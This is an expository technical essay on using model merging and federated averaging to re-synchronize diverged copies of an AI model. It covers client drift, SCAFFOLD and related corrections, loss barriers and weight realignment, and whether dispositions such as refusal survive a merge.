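# Model merging and federated averaging as ways to re-synchronize diverged copies of an AI model

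## Why copies of a model would be averaged, and what averaging can restore

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Federated averaging (FedAvg) uses the same arithmetic during training. Copies of a network train separately for a while, a server averages their weights, and every copy restarts from the average. Either method could re-synchronize copies of an AI model that have diverged by learning separately.

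A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the network's predictions are poor) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Once training stops, a company can load the same file of weights onto thousands of machines, and the models running there will have the same knowledge and habits, however different their conversations are.

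Copies of a model stay the same only as long as nobody trains them further. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on narrower data, changes the weights, and different data change them in different ways. Suppose two copies start from the same weights, called the base model, and one trains on legal contracts while the other trains on hospital notes. Each gains new skills, but fine-tuning on new tasks also often causes catastrophic forgetting, which *Soup to go* (2025) describes as a rapid drop in performance on tasks the model had learned before. The damage can reach general knowledge that belongs to no single task, and the two copies may not lose the same things. They may also come to differ in their dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, even though nobody set out to change those.

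A developer who wants to combine the two models could train the base model again on the pooled data, but that takes another training run and requires all the data to be in one place. An ensemble, which runs both models and combines their answers, multiplies the compute needed to run a single model by the number of models. Merging takes less compute than either option. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its parents (the models whose weights went into it).

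Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model, even when both were good at the same task. The unit that does a given job in one network sits at a different, arbitrary position in the other, so averaging position by position mixes unrelated parts. Copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem. Song and Zheng call the shared starting point the most important single factor in whether language models merge well, because it ties each unit to a role before the separate training begins.

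### Hinton's argument

In the 2023 talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that averaging gives digital minds an advantage over biological ones. He starts from hardware. A machine that learned by exploiting the quirks of its own analog circuits would need very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when the circuits failed. The only way to pass that knowledge on would be for a newer machine to imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton says is slow and painful. People are in roughly the same position.

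A digital model doesn't have this problem, because the same weights run on any suitable machine. Thousands of identical copies can therefore each train on a different dataset and share what they learned by averaging their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

This is a fair account of how companies train large models. But in ordinary large-scale training, the copies pool their gradients at every step, so they never diverge. The word "agents" suggests a looser arrangement, such as copies that work on separate jobs for weeks before pooling their changes. The success of GPT-4 is good evidence that pooling works when it happens at every step, but rather weak evidence that it works after weeks of separate changes.

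The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a central model, "mega-Sundar", that constantly spawns specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. It predicts that this will go beyond naive gradient averaging, and mentions written summaries, shared internal representations and surgical edits to the weights. These are conjectures about future methods, while averaging is the one that people can test now.

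### The dispute over composable fine-tunes

In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, devrandom (2024) argued that the hardware needed to train a human-level AI would be enough to run about a million copies of it. The estimate uses Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 24,000 GPUs. One GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, so at 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. devrandom expected these copies to collaborate better than people do, partly because their weights are identical, so a fine-tune made for one would work in all.

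A commenter under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objected that this holds only if fine-tunes are composable and that, as far as the commenter could tell, they aren't. Fine-tuning on one task subtly degrades performance on others. That hardly matters for a few light fine-tunes, but you probably can't merge a million independently fine-tuned models into one model of the same size that does all million tasks equally well.

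When someone in the thread doubted that there was evidence for this, someone replied with two points, catastrophic forgetting and limited capacity. A model with 7 billion weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information, so a full model has to lose old information to store new information. I don't think either point is decisive. Catastrophic forgetting happens when one model trains on task A and then on task B, whereas a merge combines two models that trained on A and B separately. Interference between those models is a different process and has to be measured separately. The capacity limit is real, but it matters only if the model is close to full, and nobody in the thread showed that it would be.

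Another commenter countered that a fine-tune is just gradient steps on some data followed by a parameter update, and that training across many GPUs already combines such updates all the time. This works even when the machines are out of sync. People talk about training "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but they are training something like 512 instances and repeatedly combining their updates. The commenter wrote that anyone who accepts this has conceded the principle, and the rest is "merely a matter of haggling over how much efficiency you lose".

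The doubter replied that the two commenters meant different things by "task". Parallel workers in a training run draw their batches from one distribution, but the doubter meant tasks as different as predicting DNA sequences and predicting computer code. The doubter expected a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on the GenBank DNA database to beat one of the same size trained on GenBank plus all the code on GitHub. The other commenter didn't find that obvious, and added that even if protein models and Python models couldn't exchange updates, models within each family still could.

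Much of this disagreement goes away once both sides specify how long the copies were apart and how much their data differed. The rebuttal is right about copies that constantly combine their updates while learning from similar data. The doubt is about copies that first specialize for a long time, and success with frequent merging doesn't show that these can be merged too. Efficiency also isn't the only concern, since a merged model could score well on average and still have lost a disposition that all its users relied on.

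The system the rebuttal favors also involves very little merging. Millions of running copies work as usual and, when they occasionally come across something new or hard, send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster. The cluster does the learning and sends out an updated model, so that no copy is more than hours behind. The post's author, devrandom, argued similarly in *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies* that the knowledge worth internalizing is much sparser than the work the copies do, so a single periodic fine-tune, sent to every copy, would be enough. In the thread, devrandom suggested perhaps one an hour. If learning works like this, the copies never diverge and there is nothing to re-synchronize. Copies do diverge when they train locally, either because their data can't leave the place where they work or because the developer wants specialists. devrandom also wanted specialists,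 to address the worry that a million identical copies would share the same blind spots.

### How long the copies train apart

Three practices are called averaging, and they differ mainly in the synchronization interval, $H$, which is the number of training steps each copy takes on its own between averages.

With $H = 1$, each copy computes a gradient on its own batch of data at every step, the cluster averages these gradients, and all copies apply the same update. Averaging the weights after the step would give the same result, at least for plain gradient descent. If every copy starts at $\theta$ and copy $k$ moves to $\theta - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its gradient and $\eta$ the step size, then the averaged weights are $\theta$ minus $\eta$ times the average gradient.

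With a larger $H$ this equivalence breaks down, because each copy computes its second gradient from a point that the others haven't reached. This is the territory of FedAvg. In round $t$, every copy starts from the shared weights $\theta^{(t)}$, trains for $H$ steps on its own data and arrives at $\theta_k^{(t,H)}$. The server then computes

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{(t,H)}$$

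and sends the result to everyone. Here $K$ is the number of copies, $n_k$ the number of training examples that copy $k$ has, and $n$ the total, so a copy with more data counts for more. The gain is in communication. A full set of weights for the 7-billion-parameter model in the LessWrong example takes up 28 gigabytes, and a gradient at the same precision is just as large. Exchanging 28 gigabytes once every 500 steps means 500 times less traffic than exchanging it at every step. The price is client drift, the movement of each copy toward whatever is best for its own data, which can slow or bias the shared model.

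The third practice is to let the copies finish their training and merge them once. Here it helps to work with the task vector, which is everything that a copy's separate training changed:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_k$ the finished copy. The plain average of $K$ copies equals the base model plus the average of their task vectors, so with a common starting point it makes no difference whether one averages weights, as FedAvg does, or weight changes, as in Hinton's description.

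By the same arithmetic, a weight change that is identical in all the copies keeps its full size in the average. If only one copy in ten has the change and that weight is unchanged in the other nine, the average keeps a tenth of it. Networks aren't linear, so the behavior the change produces may fade by much more or much less than that, and other merging rules, such as TIES-Merging, edit the task vectors before combining them. Still, averaging might weaken some traits more than others, which is a reason to distinguish shared traits, which all the parents have, from unshared traits, which only some of them have.

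### Identical to what?

Re-synchronization means merging the diverged copies and loading the result into all of them. Afterwards the copies are identical, by construction. They would be just as identical if the merged model were bad at everything. They would also be identical if the developer skipped the merge, reloaded the base model everywhere and threw away all that the copies had learned. So the fact that copies agree after a merge is no evidence that merging works. The evidence has to answer three other questions:

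1. What do the copies become identical to? The merged model might behave like its parents where they agree, like the base model, like whichever parent changed most, or like none of them. If every parent refused harmful requests, the merged model should too, and it shouldn't do things that no parent did.
2. How much of each copy's learning survives? The measure is retention, the level of a behavior in the merged model as a share of its level in the parent or of some other stated baseline. It has to be measured copy by copy, since a good average can hide the complete loss of what one copy learned.
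3. How far apart can the copies go before the next merge? The interval $H$ is part of the answer. So is heterogeneity, the degree to which the copies' data or objectives differ, because a thousand steps on similar data may do less harm than a hundred on conflicting data.

Reloading the base model restores its dispositions perfectly but discards everything the copies have learned. Averaging at every step keeps the copies from diverging, but it requires constant communication and prevents them from specializing between averages. The interesting cases lie between these two.

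They also depend on the kind of copies being merged. A developer may merge models with distinct roles, such as one for mathematics and one for code. Copies of an assistant that learn from whatever their users bring them would overlap irregularly in what they learn. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that it has been unclear whether the advantages reported for models with distinct roles carry over to models without them. The second case may well be more relevant to re-synchronization.

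No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. Theorists can prove that an average will stay close to a good solution under stated assumptions, but their equations describe weights and loss and don't include dispositions such as refusal. Controlled experiments can measure dispositions directly by giving the parents and the merged model the same prompts, but most use models much smaller than those companies deploy, and many measure the result after only one merge.

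Large distributed training runs test the interval at realistic scale, but the reported results are mostly loss. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, very few of which relate to harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing such requests while its loss barely changed. Developers' reports can show that a company found merging good enough to use in a product, but they can't show how much the merging contributed unless the developer also built the same model without it.

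## What optimization theory says about copies that train apart between averages

Most of what theorists have proved about copies that train apart concerns FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it so that phones could train a shared model without uploading their owners' photos and messages. Each phone holds a copy (the literature says "client"), and a round goes like this:

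1. The server picks a random fraction of the copies and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen copy splits its own data into batches and makes one or more passes over them, taking one gradient step per batch.
3. The server takes the weighted average of the returned weights and starts the next round from it.

McMahan and colleagues let the copies take many steps before averaging and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than training that synchronizes at every step. The extreme case is to average only once, after the copies have finished training. McMahan and colleagues note that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a model averaged this way can in the worst case be no better than one trained on a single copy's data, even if all the copies draw their data from the same source.

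### Client drift in a two-copy example

A model with a single weight $x$ shows what goes wrong between these extremes. Copy 1 has the loss $\tfrac12 x^2$, lowest at 0, and copy 2 has the loss $\tfrac32 (x-4)^2$, lowest at 4. Joint training would minimize the average of the two. Their slopes, $x$ and $3(x-4)$, cancel at $x = 3$. This joint optimum is closer to 4 than to 0 because copy 2's loss has three times the curvature, so the same distance from its minimum raises the loss three times as much.

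Now let the copies train separately with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies copy 1's distance from 0 by 0.9 and copy 2's distance from 4 by 0.7. If both start a round at $x$ and take $H$ steps, their average is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.9^H x\right] + \tfrac12\left[4 + 0.7^H (x-4)\right].$$

Repeated averaging settles where this average equals the $x$ that the round started from. Setting them equal and solving gives

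$$x_H = \frac{4\,(1-0.7^H)}{(1-0.9^H)+(1-0.7^H)}.$$

| Steps between merges ($H$) | Merged model settles at | Copies just before each merge | Gap between copies | Merged model's loss for copy 1 | Merged model's loss for copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.70 and 3.30 | 0.60 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 2.36 and 3.47 | 1.11 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.58 and 3.78 | 2.20 | 3.59 | 2.61 |
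| 10 | 2.39 | 0.84 and 3.95 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 3.86 |
| without limit | 2.00 | 0 and 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

With one step per round, each copy moves the merged model in proportion to the slope of its loss, so copy 2's steeper loss counts for more. With many steps, both copies nearly reach their own optima, and the steepness of their losses no longer matters. The merged model therefore moves toward the midpoint between the two optima, which raises copy 2's loss from 1.5 to 6 and lowers copy 1's.

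The same algebra works for any number of equally weighted copies with quadratic losses. If copy $k$ has curvature $a_k$ and its own optimum at $m_k$, averaging settles at

$$x_H = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = 1-(1-\eta a_k)^H,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_k$ is the fraction of the way to its own optimum that the copy covers between merges. If all the curvatures are equal, all the $w_k$ are equal too, and the answer is the plain mean of the optima. With equal curvatures, that mean is also the joint optimum, so the bias vanishes for every $H$. Two copies that both have curvature 1, with optima at 0 and 4, are about 2.6 apart after ten steps, and yet they average to exactly the right answer. The distance between copies is therefore a bad measure of how much harm a merge will do.

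Regular averaging can thus settle on a compromise that joint training would not have produced. A developer who merged these copies every ten steps would see the merged model stop changing at 2.39 and might reasonably conclude that the re-synchronization had worked. The developer could not tell from the merged models alone that the joint optimum is at 3.

Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, proved the general version for quadratic losses. FedAvg behaves like ordinary gradient descent on a different loss, which they call the surrogate. The surrogate matches the true loss when copies take one step between averages, but as the number of steps grows, its minimum moves toward the mean of the copies' own optima. A more sophisticated server optimizer doesn't help much, because it mainly changes how fast the merged model reaches the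 surrogate's minimum and doesn't move that minimum.

A smaller learning rate helps. At $H = 10$, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the settling point in the example from 2.39 to 2.93. But it also slows convergence. Each round leaves 19% of the distance to the settling point at the higher rate and 82% at the lower rate, which is slightly worse than the 80% that plain one-step averaging leaves at a rate of 0.1. So at the lower rate, the copies do ten times as much computation per round as in one-step averaging without needing less communication, and the answer is still slightly off. Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, call this a conflict between speed and accuracy, and point out that it persists even when every copy computes exact gradients and takes part in every round.

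### What drift costs in rounds

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*, asked how many rounds FedAvg needs if the developer may choose the learning rates to suit the desired accuracy. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and with all copies taking part, their bound is

$$R = \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu H K \varepsilon} + \frac{\sqrt{L}\,G}{\mu\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + \frac{B^2 L}{\mu}\right).$$

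Here $R$ is the number of rounds, $\varepsilon$ the error the developer will accept, $K$ the number of copies and $H$ the number of local steps. $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in each copy's gradients from computing them on small batches. $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the losses. $G$ and $B$ limit how much the copies' gradients differ. At any point, the average squared size of these gradients is at most $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared size of the joint gradient. The $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

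More copies and more local steps reduce the noise term in the bound, but neither reduces the disagreement term, which depends on $G$ and doesn't contain $H$. In the two-copy example, the slopes at the joint optimum are 3 and −3, so $G$ is at least 3, and this disagreement adds to the bound however long the copies train between merges.

Because an upper bound like this could be loose, Karimireddy and colleagues also proved a lower bound. They constructed losses on which FedAvg's error after $R$ rounds is at least of order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$, even with no noise and as few as two local steps. At that rate, cutting the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many rounds, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the same kind of loss shrinks its error by a constant factor every round. So in bad cases, letting copies train apart is worse than synchronizing them after every step, even if only the number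 of communication rounds matters.

### SCAFFOLD's correction

SCAFFOLD removes the disagreement term by giving each copy a memory of how its own slope differs from everybody's. These memories are called control variates. Copy $k$ keeps one, $c_k$, which estimates its own gradient, and the server keeps their average, $c$. All of them can start at zero. A round with every copy taking part goes as follows:

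1. The server sends out the merged weights $x$ and the average control variate $c$.
2. Each copy starts at $x$ and takes $H$ steps. At each step, it computes its own gradient, subtracts $c_k$, adds $c$ and moves against the result.
3. Each copy updates $c_k$. It can compute its gradient afresh at $x$, which takes another pass over its data, or it can use the average of the gradients it computed during the round, which costs nothing extra.
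4. The server averages the copies' weights and their control variates.

Subtracting $c_k$ and adding $c$ replaces the pull toward the copy's own optimum with a pull toward the joint one. Ideally each copy would use the gradient of the joint loss at every step, but that would require constant communication. SCAFFOLD approximates this gradient from information at most a round or so old.

Suppose the two copies have run FedAvg with $H = 10$ until the merged model settled at 2.39, and then switch to SCAFFOLD, using the fresh gradient at $x$ to update each control variate. In the first round all control variates are zero, so the copies train exactly as before and the merged model stays at 2.39. Copy 1 then records its slope at that point, which is also 2.39, and copy 2 records −4.82, so the average slope is −1.21.

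In the next round, copy 1's corrected slope is $x - 2.39 - 1.21$, so it moves toward 3.61 instead of 0, while copy 2 moves toward 2.80 instead of 4. After ten steps they are at 3.18 and 2.79, and their average is 2.985. The following rounds overshoot to 3.10 and then 3.02, because the control variates lag a round behind, before the model converges to 3. At that point the control variates are 3 and −3 with an average of 0, both corrected slopes are zero, and neither copy moves however many steps it takes.

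SCAFFOLD therefore removes the gap of 3.12 between the copies along with the bias. This helps re-synchronization, but SCAFFOLD fixes drift by preventing the copies from specializing. It would defeat the purpose of separate training for a developer who wants one copy to specialize in mathematics and another in law between merges.

SCAFFOLD's bound keeps the noise term, drops the term with $G$ and replaces $B^2L/\mu$ with $L/\mu$, so it no longer depends on how much the copies disagree. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They divided the data among 100 copies, 20 of which took part in each round, and counted the rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. When they sorted the data so that each copy got different characters, FedAvg needed 258 rounds with 5 local steps, 711 with 50 and over 1,000 with 100. Training that synchronized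 at every step needed 317. SCAFFOLD needed 77 rounds with 5 local steps and 266 with 100, so its advantage over synchronizing at every step also shrank with longer intervals, but it never did worse.

The results were very different when 10% of each copy's data came from a common random mix. FedAvg then improved with longer intervals, from 74 rounds with 5 steps between averages to 18 with 100, and SCAFFOLD went from 62 to 11. The ranking was the same with small neural networks, but the differences were modest. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 80.1% accuracy and FedAvg 78.7%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the network tests are too few for firm conclusions. Still, the classifier result suggests that mixing some common data into every copy's training could help as much as using a better algorithm.

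### FedProx and FedNova

FedProx tries to limit drift by adding a penalty to each copy's loss, equal to $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance from the last merged model. In the two-copy example at $H = 10$, the formula that Mitra and colleagues derived gives a settling point of 2.50 with $\lambda = 1$, up from 2.39 without the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$ the settling point moves to 2.87, but each round then leaves 84% of the remaining distance, so ten penalized steps achieve less than one ordinary step. The penalty slows the copies' movement toward the joint optimum about as much as their movement toward their own optima. In the EMNIST test, FedProx was slower than FedAvg in every setting, though Karimireddy and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1 and note that tuning might have improved it.

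FedNova corrects a different bias. In FedAvg, each copy makes the same number of passes over its data, so a copy with more data takes more steps. Its extra data then counts twice, once in the server's weighting and again because the copy has moved further. In *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020), Wang, Liu and colleagues worked out the effect for quadratic losses of equal curvature and a small learning rate. If two equally weighted copies with optima at 0 and 4 take 10 and 30 steps, averaging them settles at 3, though the joint optimum is 2. FedNova divides each copy's change by its number of steps before averaging, which restores the intended weighting.

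When all copies take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so in the two-copy example it also settles at 2.39. Mitra and colleagues proved that FedNova can still converge to the wrong point when the copies' losses have different curvatures. Their method, FedLin, combines a gradient correction like SCAFFOLD's with a separate learning rate for each copy, and reaches the true optimum even when the copies work at different speeds. They also found simple quadratic losses on which FedLin gains nothing from extra local steps between averages.

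More recent work still treats the end point of averaging as the minimum of the wrong loss. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) bounds the slope of the true loss at that point and shows that the slope can range from zero, when all copies have the same data and losses, up to the bound.

### Curvature, noise and the number of copies

The equal-curvature case in the example is part of a broader pattern. Karimireddy and colleagues proved for quadratic losses that the value of local steps under SCAFFOLD depends on $\delta$, the largest difference between one copy's curvature and the average curvature, and not on how far apart the copies' optima are. Ignoring constants, the best interval is $H = L/\delta$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, because further steps add computation without saving rounds. In the two-copy example, the curvatures of 1 and 3 give $L = 3$ and $\delta = 1$, so only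 the first few steps help.

Neural networks don't have quadratic losses, and for years the result didn't extend to them cleanly. An analysis that Luo and colleagues published in 2025 covered other losses but depended on $\sqrt{L\delta}$ instead of $\delta$. If $L$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 1, that is ten times worse. Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, closed this gap for convex losses. With exact gradients, the error after $R$ rounds is of order

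$$\left(\frac{L}{H}+\delta\right)\frac{D^2}{R},$$

where $D$ is the initial distance from the optimum. Longer intervals shrink $L/H$ until $\delta$ dominates, and after that they achieve nothing. Matching lower bounds show that no better analysis of these versions of SCAFFOLD could remove the limit. For nonconvex losses, which include those of neural networks, Tovmasvan and colleagues proved a similar result, but for a variant in which only one copy trains locally in each round.

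They also found that if some copies sit out a round and only the participants refresh their control variates, the full benefit of longer intervals can disappear, even when all the copies have identical losses. Copies of an assistant that are sometimes busy or offline would be in this position.

The other recent advance concerns linear speed-up, which means that doubling the number of copies halves the gradient steps each must take. This is much of the reason to train many copies at once. Karimireddy and colleagues had obtained it only by shrinking the local learning rate and enlarging the server's, which makes the method behave much like training that synchronizes every step. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) proved linear speed-up for strongly convex losses without adjusting the learning rates in this way, up to some maximum number of copies.

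Their analysis also shows that SCAFFOLD removes the part of FedAvg's bias that comes from differences between the copies, but not the part that comes from noise in their gradients. The noise part vanishes for quadratic losses, where the slope changes in proportion to $x$ and random errors cancel. On other losses the errors don't quite cancel, and adding more copies doesn't help because the noise shifts them all in the same direction. Even copies with identical data can therefore average to slightly the wrong point, though the bias is small when the learning rate is small.

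### Whether drift matters in practice

Jianyu Wang, who led the work on FedNova, later argued that theorists had overstated the importance of drift. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) start by noting that theory predicts SCAFFOLD should easily beat FedAvg, yet the two perform about equally well on many realistic datasets.

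Their explanation is that the usual bounds add up how far each copy drifts without accounting for direction. If one copy drifts left and another drifts right by the same amount, the average doesn't move. They propose measuring the average drift at the optimum instead. Every copy starts at the joint optimum and trains for $H$ steps, then the copies are averaged. The measure is how far the average has moved per step, relative to the learning rate. In the two-copy example with $H = 10$, the copies go from 3 to 1.05 and 3.97. Their average is 2.51, so the drifts only partly cancel. With equal curvatures they would cancel completely, however large $G$ was.

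Wang and colleagues measured this quantity on handwritten characters grouped by writer and on next-word prediction for posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. It stayed close to zero as the interval grew. During a FedAvg run on the handwriting data, the standard bound was about ten times the real bias at rounds 50 and 100. Both rose slowly with the number of local steps and then leveled off, whereas under the theory's assumption the bias would grow with the square of that number.

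The measurements are good evidence that drift is harmless for the kind of learning tested, but it is less clear that this carries over to re-synchronizing an AI model. Wang and colleagues prove that the average drift vanishes as the number of copies grows, in a theoretical model where all copies share the same rule linking inputs to correct outputs and differ only in which inputs they see and in random errors. This happens because independent errors average out. Thousands of phones predicting the next word come fairly close to these conditions, but five specialist models don't, because there are too few of them for errors to cancel and they may have learned opposite responses to the same prompt. If one company trains its copy to answer legal questions and another trains its copy to decline them, the difference isn't a random error that averaging would cancel. Wang and colleagues suggest that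 when the average drift is very large, giving users personalized models may be better than looking for a cleverer way to average.

*On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) compared copies of an image classifier after separate training and found that they differed most in the deeper layers, especially the last, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Copies can therefore represent an input in similar ways but still produce different answers. In a language model, this would be more worrying than a difference in representation, but an image classifier is weak evidence about where a language model stores its dispositions.

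### What the loss leaves out

All of these theorems concern an explicit loss, and they assume that the update each copy reports is the true result of its training. McMahan and colleagues describe FedAvg as suited to tasks where the data on each copy are enough to specify the training objective. A disposition may not appear in that objective. Suppose that copies of an assistant train on customer emails, none of which contains a harmful request. The joint loss is the same whether or not the merged model refuses such requests, so even if SCAFFOLD reached the exact joint optimum, that would not show whether the model still refuses them.

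Assuming strong convexity makes it easy to miss that a low loss doesn't determine how a model behaves. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so reaching it fixes the model's weights and therefore its behavior. A large network can have many settings of its weights with nearly the same loss but different behavior on prompts outside the training data. For such losses, the theorems guarantee only that the joint gradient becomes small, which can be true both of a model that refuses harmful requests and of one that doesn't.

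The joint optimum may also be the wrong target, even for behavior that the loss does measure. *Gradient Masked Federated Optimization* (2021) describes two hypothetical copies, each with a deep minimum of its own and a shallower one that both share. The averaged loss is lowest at the private minima, although a model at the shared minimum would work better on other copies' data. The paper argues that FedAvg combines the copies' objectives when it should look for patterns they have in common. Its example is a drawing of two fictional losses, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

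A developer can make the convergence results apply to refusal by including harmful requests and proper refusals in every copy's training data. The joint loss then rises if the merged model stops refusing. But this works only if refusals are common enough in the data to affect the average loss significantly.

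## What theory says about when the average of two networks still works

With a convex loss, the average of two models never has a higher loss than the mean of their losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so two good networks can average to a useless one, even when both compute the same function.

### Two equivalent networks that average to zero

A hidden unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units that computes

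$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

One network has two units. The first handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the output always equals the input $x$. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order.

| | Unit 1 (input weight, output weight) | Unit 2 (input weight, output weight) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | $x$ |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | $x$ |
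| Average of the weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaging the two networks' outputs would have given $x$, but averaging their weights gives zero for every input.

Averaging weights can give a different result from averaging outputs even without any swapping. Both networks belong to a family with input weights $w$ and $-w$ and output weights $w$ and $-w$, and every member computes $w^2x$. Network A has $w = 1$ and network B has $w = -1$. Suppose two copies of A train separately and end at $w = 1.1$ and $w = 0.9$. They compute $1.21x$ and $0.81x$, which average to $1.01x$, while the merged network has $w = 1$ and computes $x$, so its coefficient is off by 0.01. In this family the error is always $d^2/4$, where $d$ is the difference between the two values of $w$, so it is small for nearby copies and reaches 1 for A and B. Song and Zheng prove a general bound of the same form, in which the extra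 loss from averaging grows no faster than the squared distance between the models.

### Measuring the barrier

To find out whether two networks can be averaged, researchers evaluate the networks on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and subtracted the mean error of the two original networks from the highest error on the line. If the difference was below 2 percentage points, they counted the networks as linearly mode connected. The usual version today has loss in place of error:

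$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big).$$

The loss barrier between two networks is the most that the loss rises above its value at the endpoints along the straight line between their weights. Suppose a network outputs $w^2x$ and is meant to reproduce $x$, with $w=1$ in network A and $w=-1$ in network B. If the squared inputs average 1, the squared-error loss is $(w^2-1)^2$. This loss is 0 at both networks and 1 at their average, $w=0$, so the barrier is 1.

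The formula assumes that both networks have about the same loss, as *BUMP* (2026) states in its definition, but specialists may have different losses. Suppose one copy has a loss of 1 on legal questions, the other has a loss of 3, and the loss rises in a straight line between them. There is no hump, but the formula gives a barrier of 1 because it subtracts the mean loss, 2, from the highest loss, 3. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by subtracting the straight line between the two losses instead of their mean.

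### Realigning hidden units

Reordering the units in any hidden layer doesn't change a network's outputs as long as their weights and biases move with them. If $W$ holds the weights into a layer, $b$ its biases (constants added to each unit's sum), $V$ the weights out of it, and $P$ is a permutation matrix, then replacing $W$, $b$ and $V$ with $PW$, $Pb$ and $VP^\top$ gives the same outputs. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about $10^{3498}$ orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units. Two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly end up with different orderings.

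Their remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. They tried three ways of doing this:

- **Activation matching** runs the same data through both networks and pairs units that respond similarly.
- **Weight matching** pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar. Finding the best pairing for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. It takes seconds and needs no data.
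- **The straight-through estimator** searches for the ordering that gives the midpoint the lowest loss, using a training loop. It worked best, by a fairly small margin, and was by far the slowest.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. Weight matching also removed it for ResNets (a standard type of image classifier) on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were wide enough, with enough units per layer. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, the barrier fell by 67% but did not disappear. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to connect networks early in training, and they constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training is unlikely to find such a pair.

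The effect of width has some theoretical support. According to Song and Zheng, *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that sufficiently wide two-layer networks are connected in this way with high probability.

In an experiment that comes close to re-synchronization, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two classifiers on different parts of CIFAR-100. One got 20% of the examples from the first 50 of the 100 classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other got the reverse. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original classifier, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than an ensemble of the two, and worse than one network trained on all the data.

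Realigning more than two networks is harder. *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly aligns each network to the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this mean may be a bad network because the others aren't yet aligned with each other. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one network remains.

Even well-aligned networks can have mismatched activation statistics, which the REPAIR method corrects by rescaling. For large transformers, reordering may not be enough, so *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also uses continuous transformations to align independently trained vision and language models.

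### How much early training the copies must share

Copies of one model start with their units in the same order, but this alone doesn't guarantee that their average will work after they are trained separately. Frankle and colleagues trained several image classifiers for $k$ steps, made two copies of each, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training ($k = 0$), error on the line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network.

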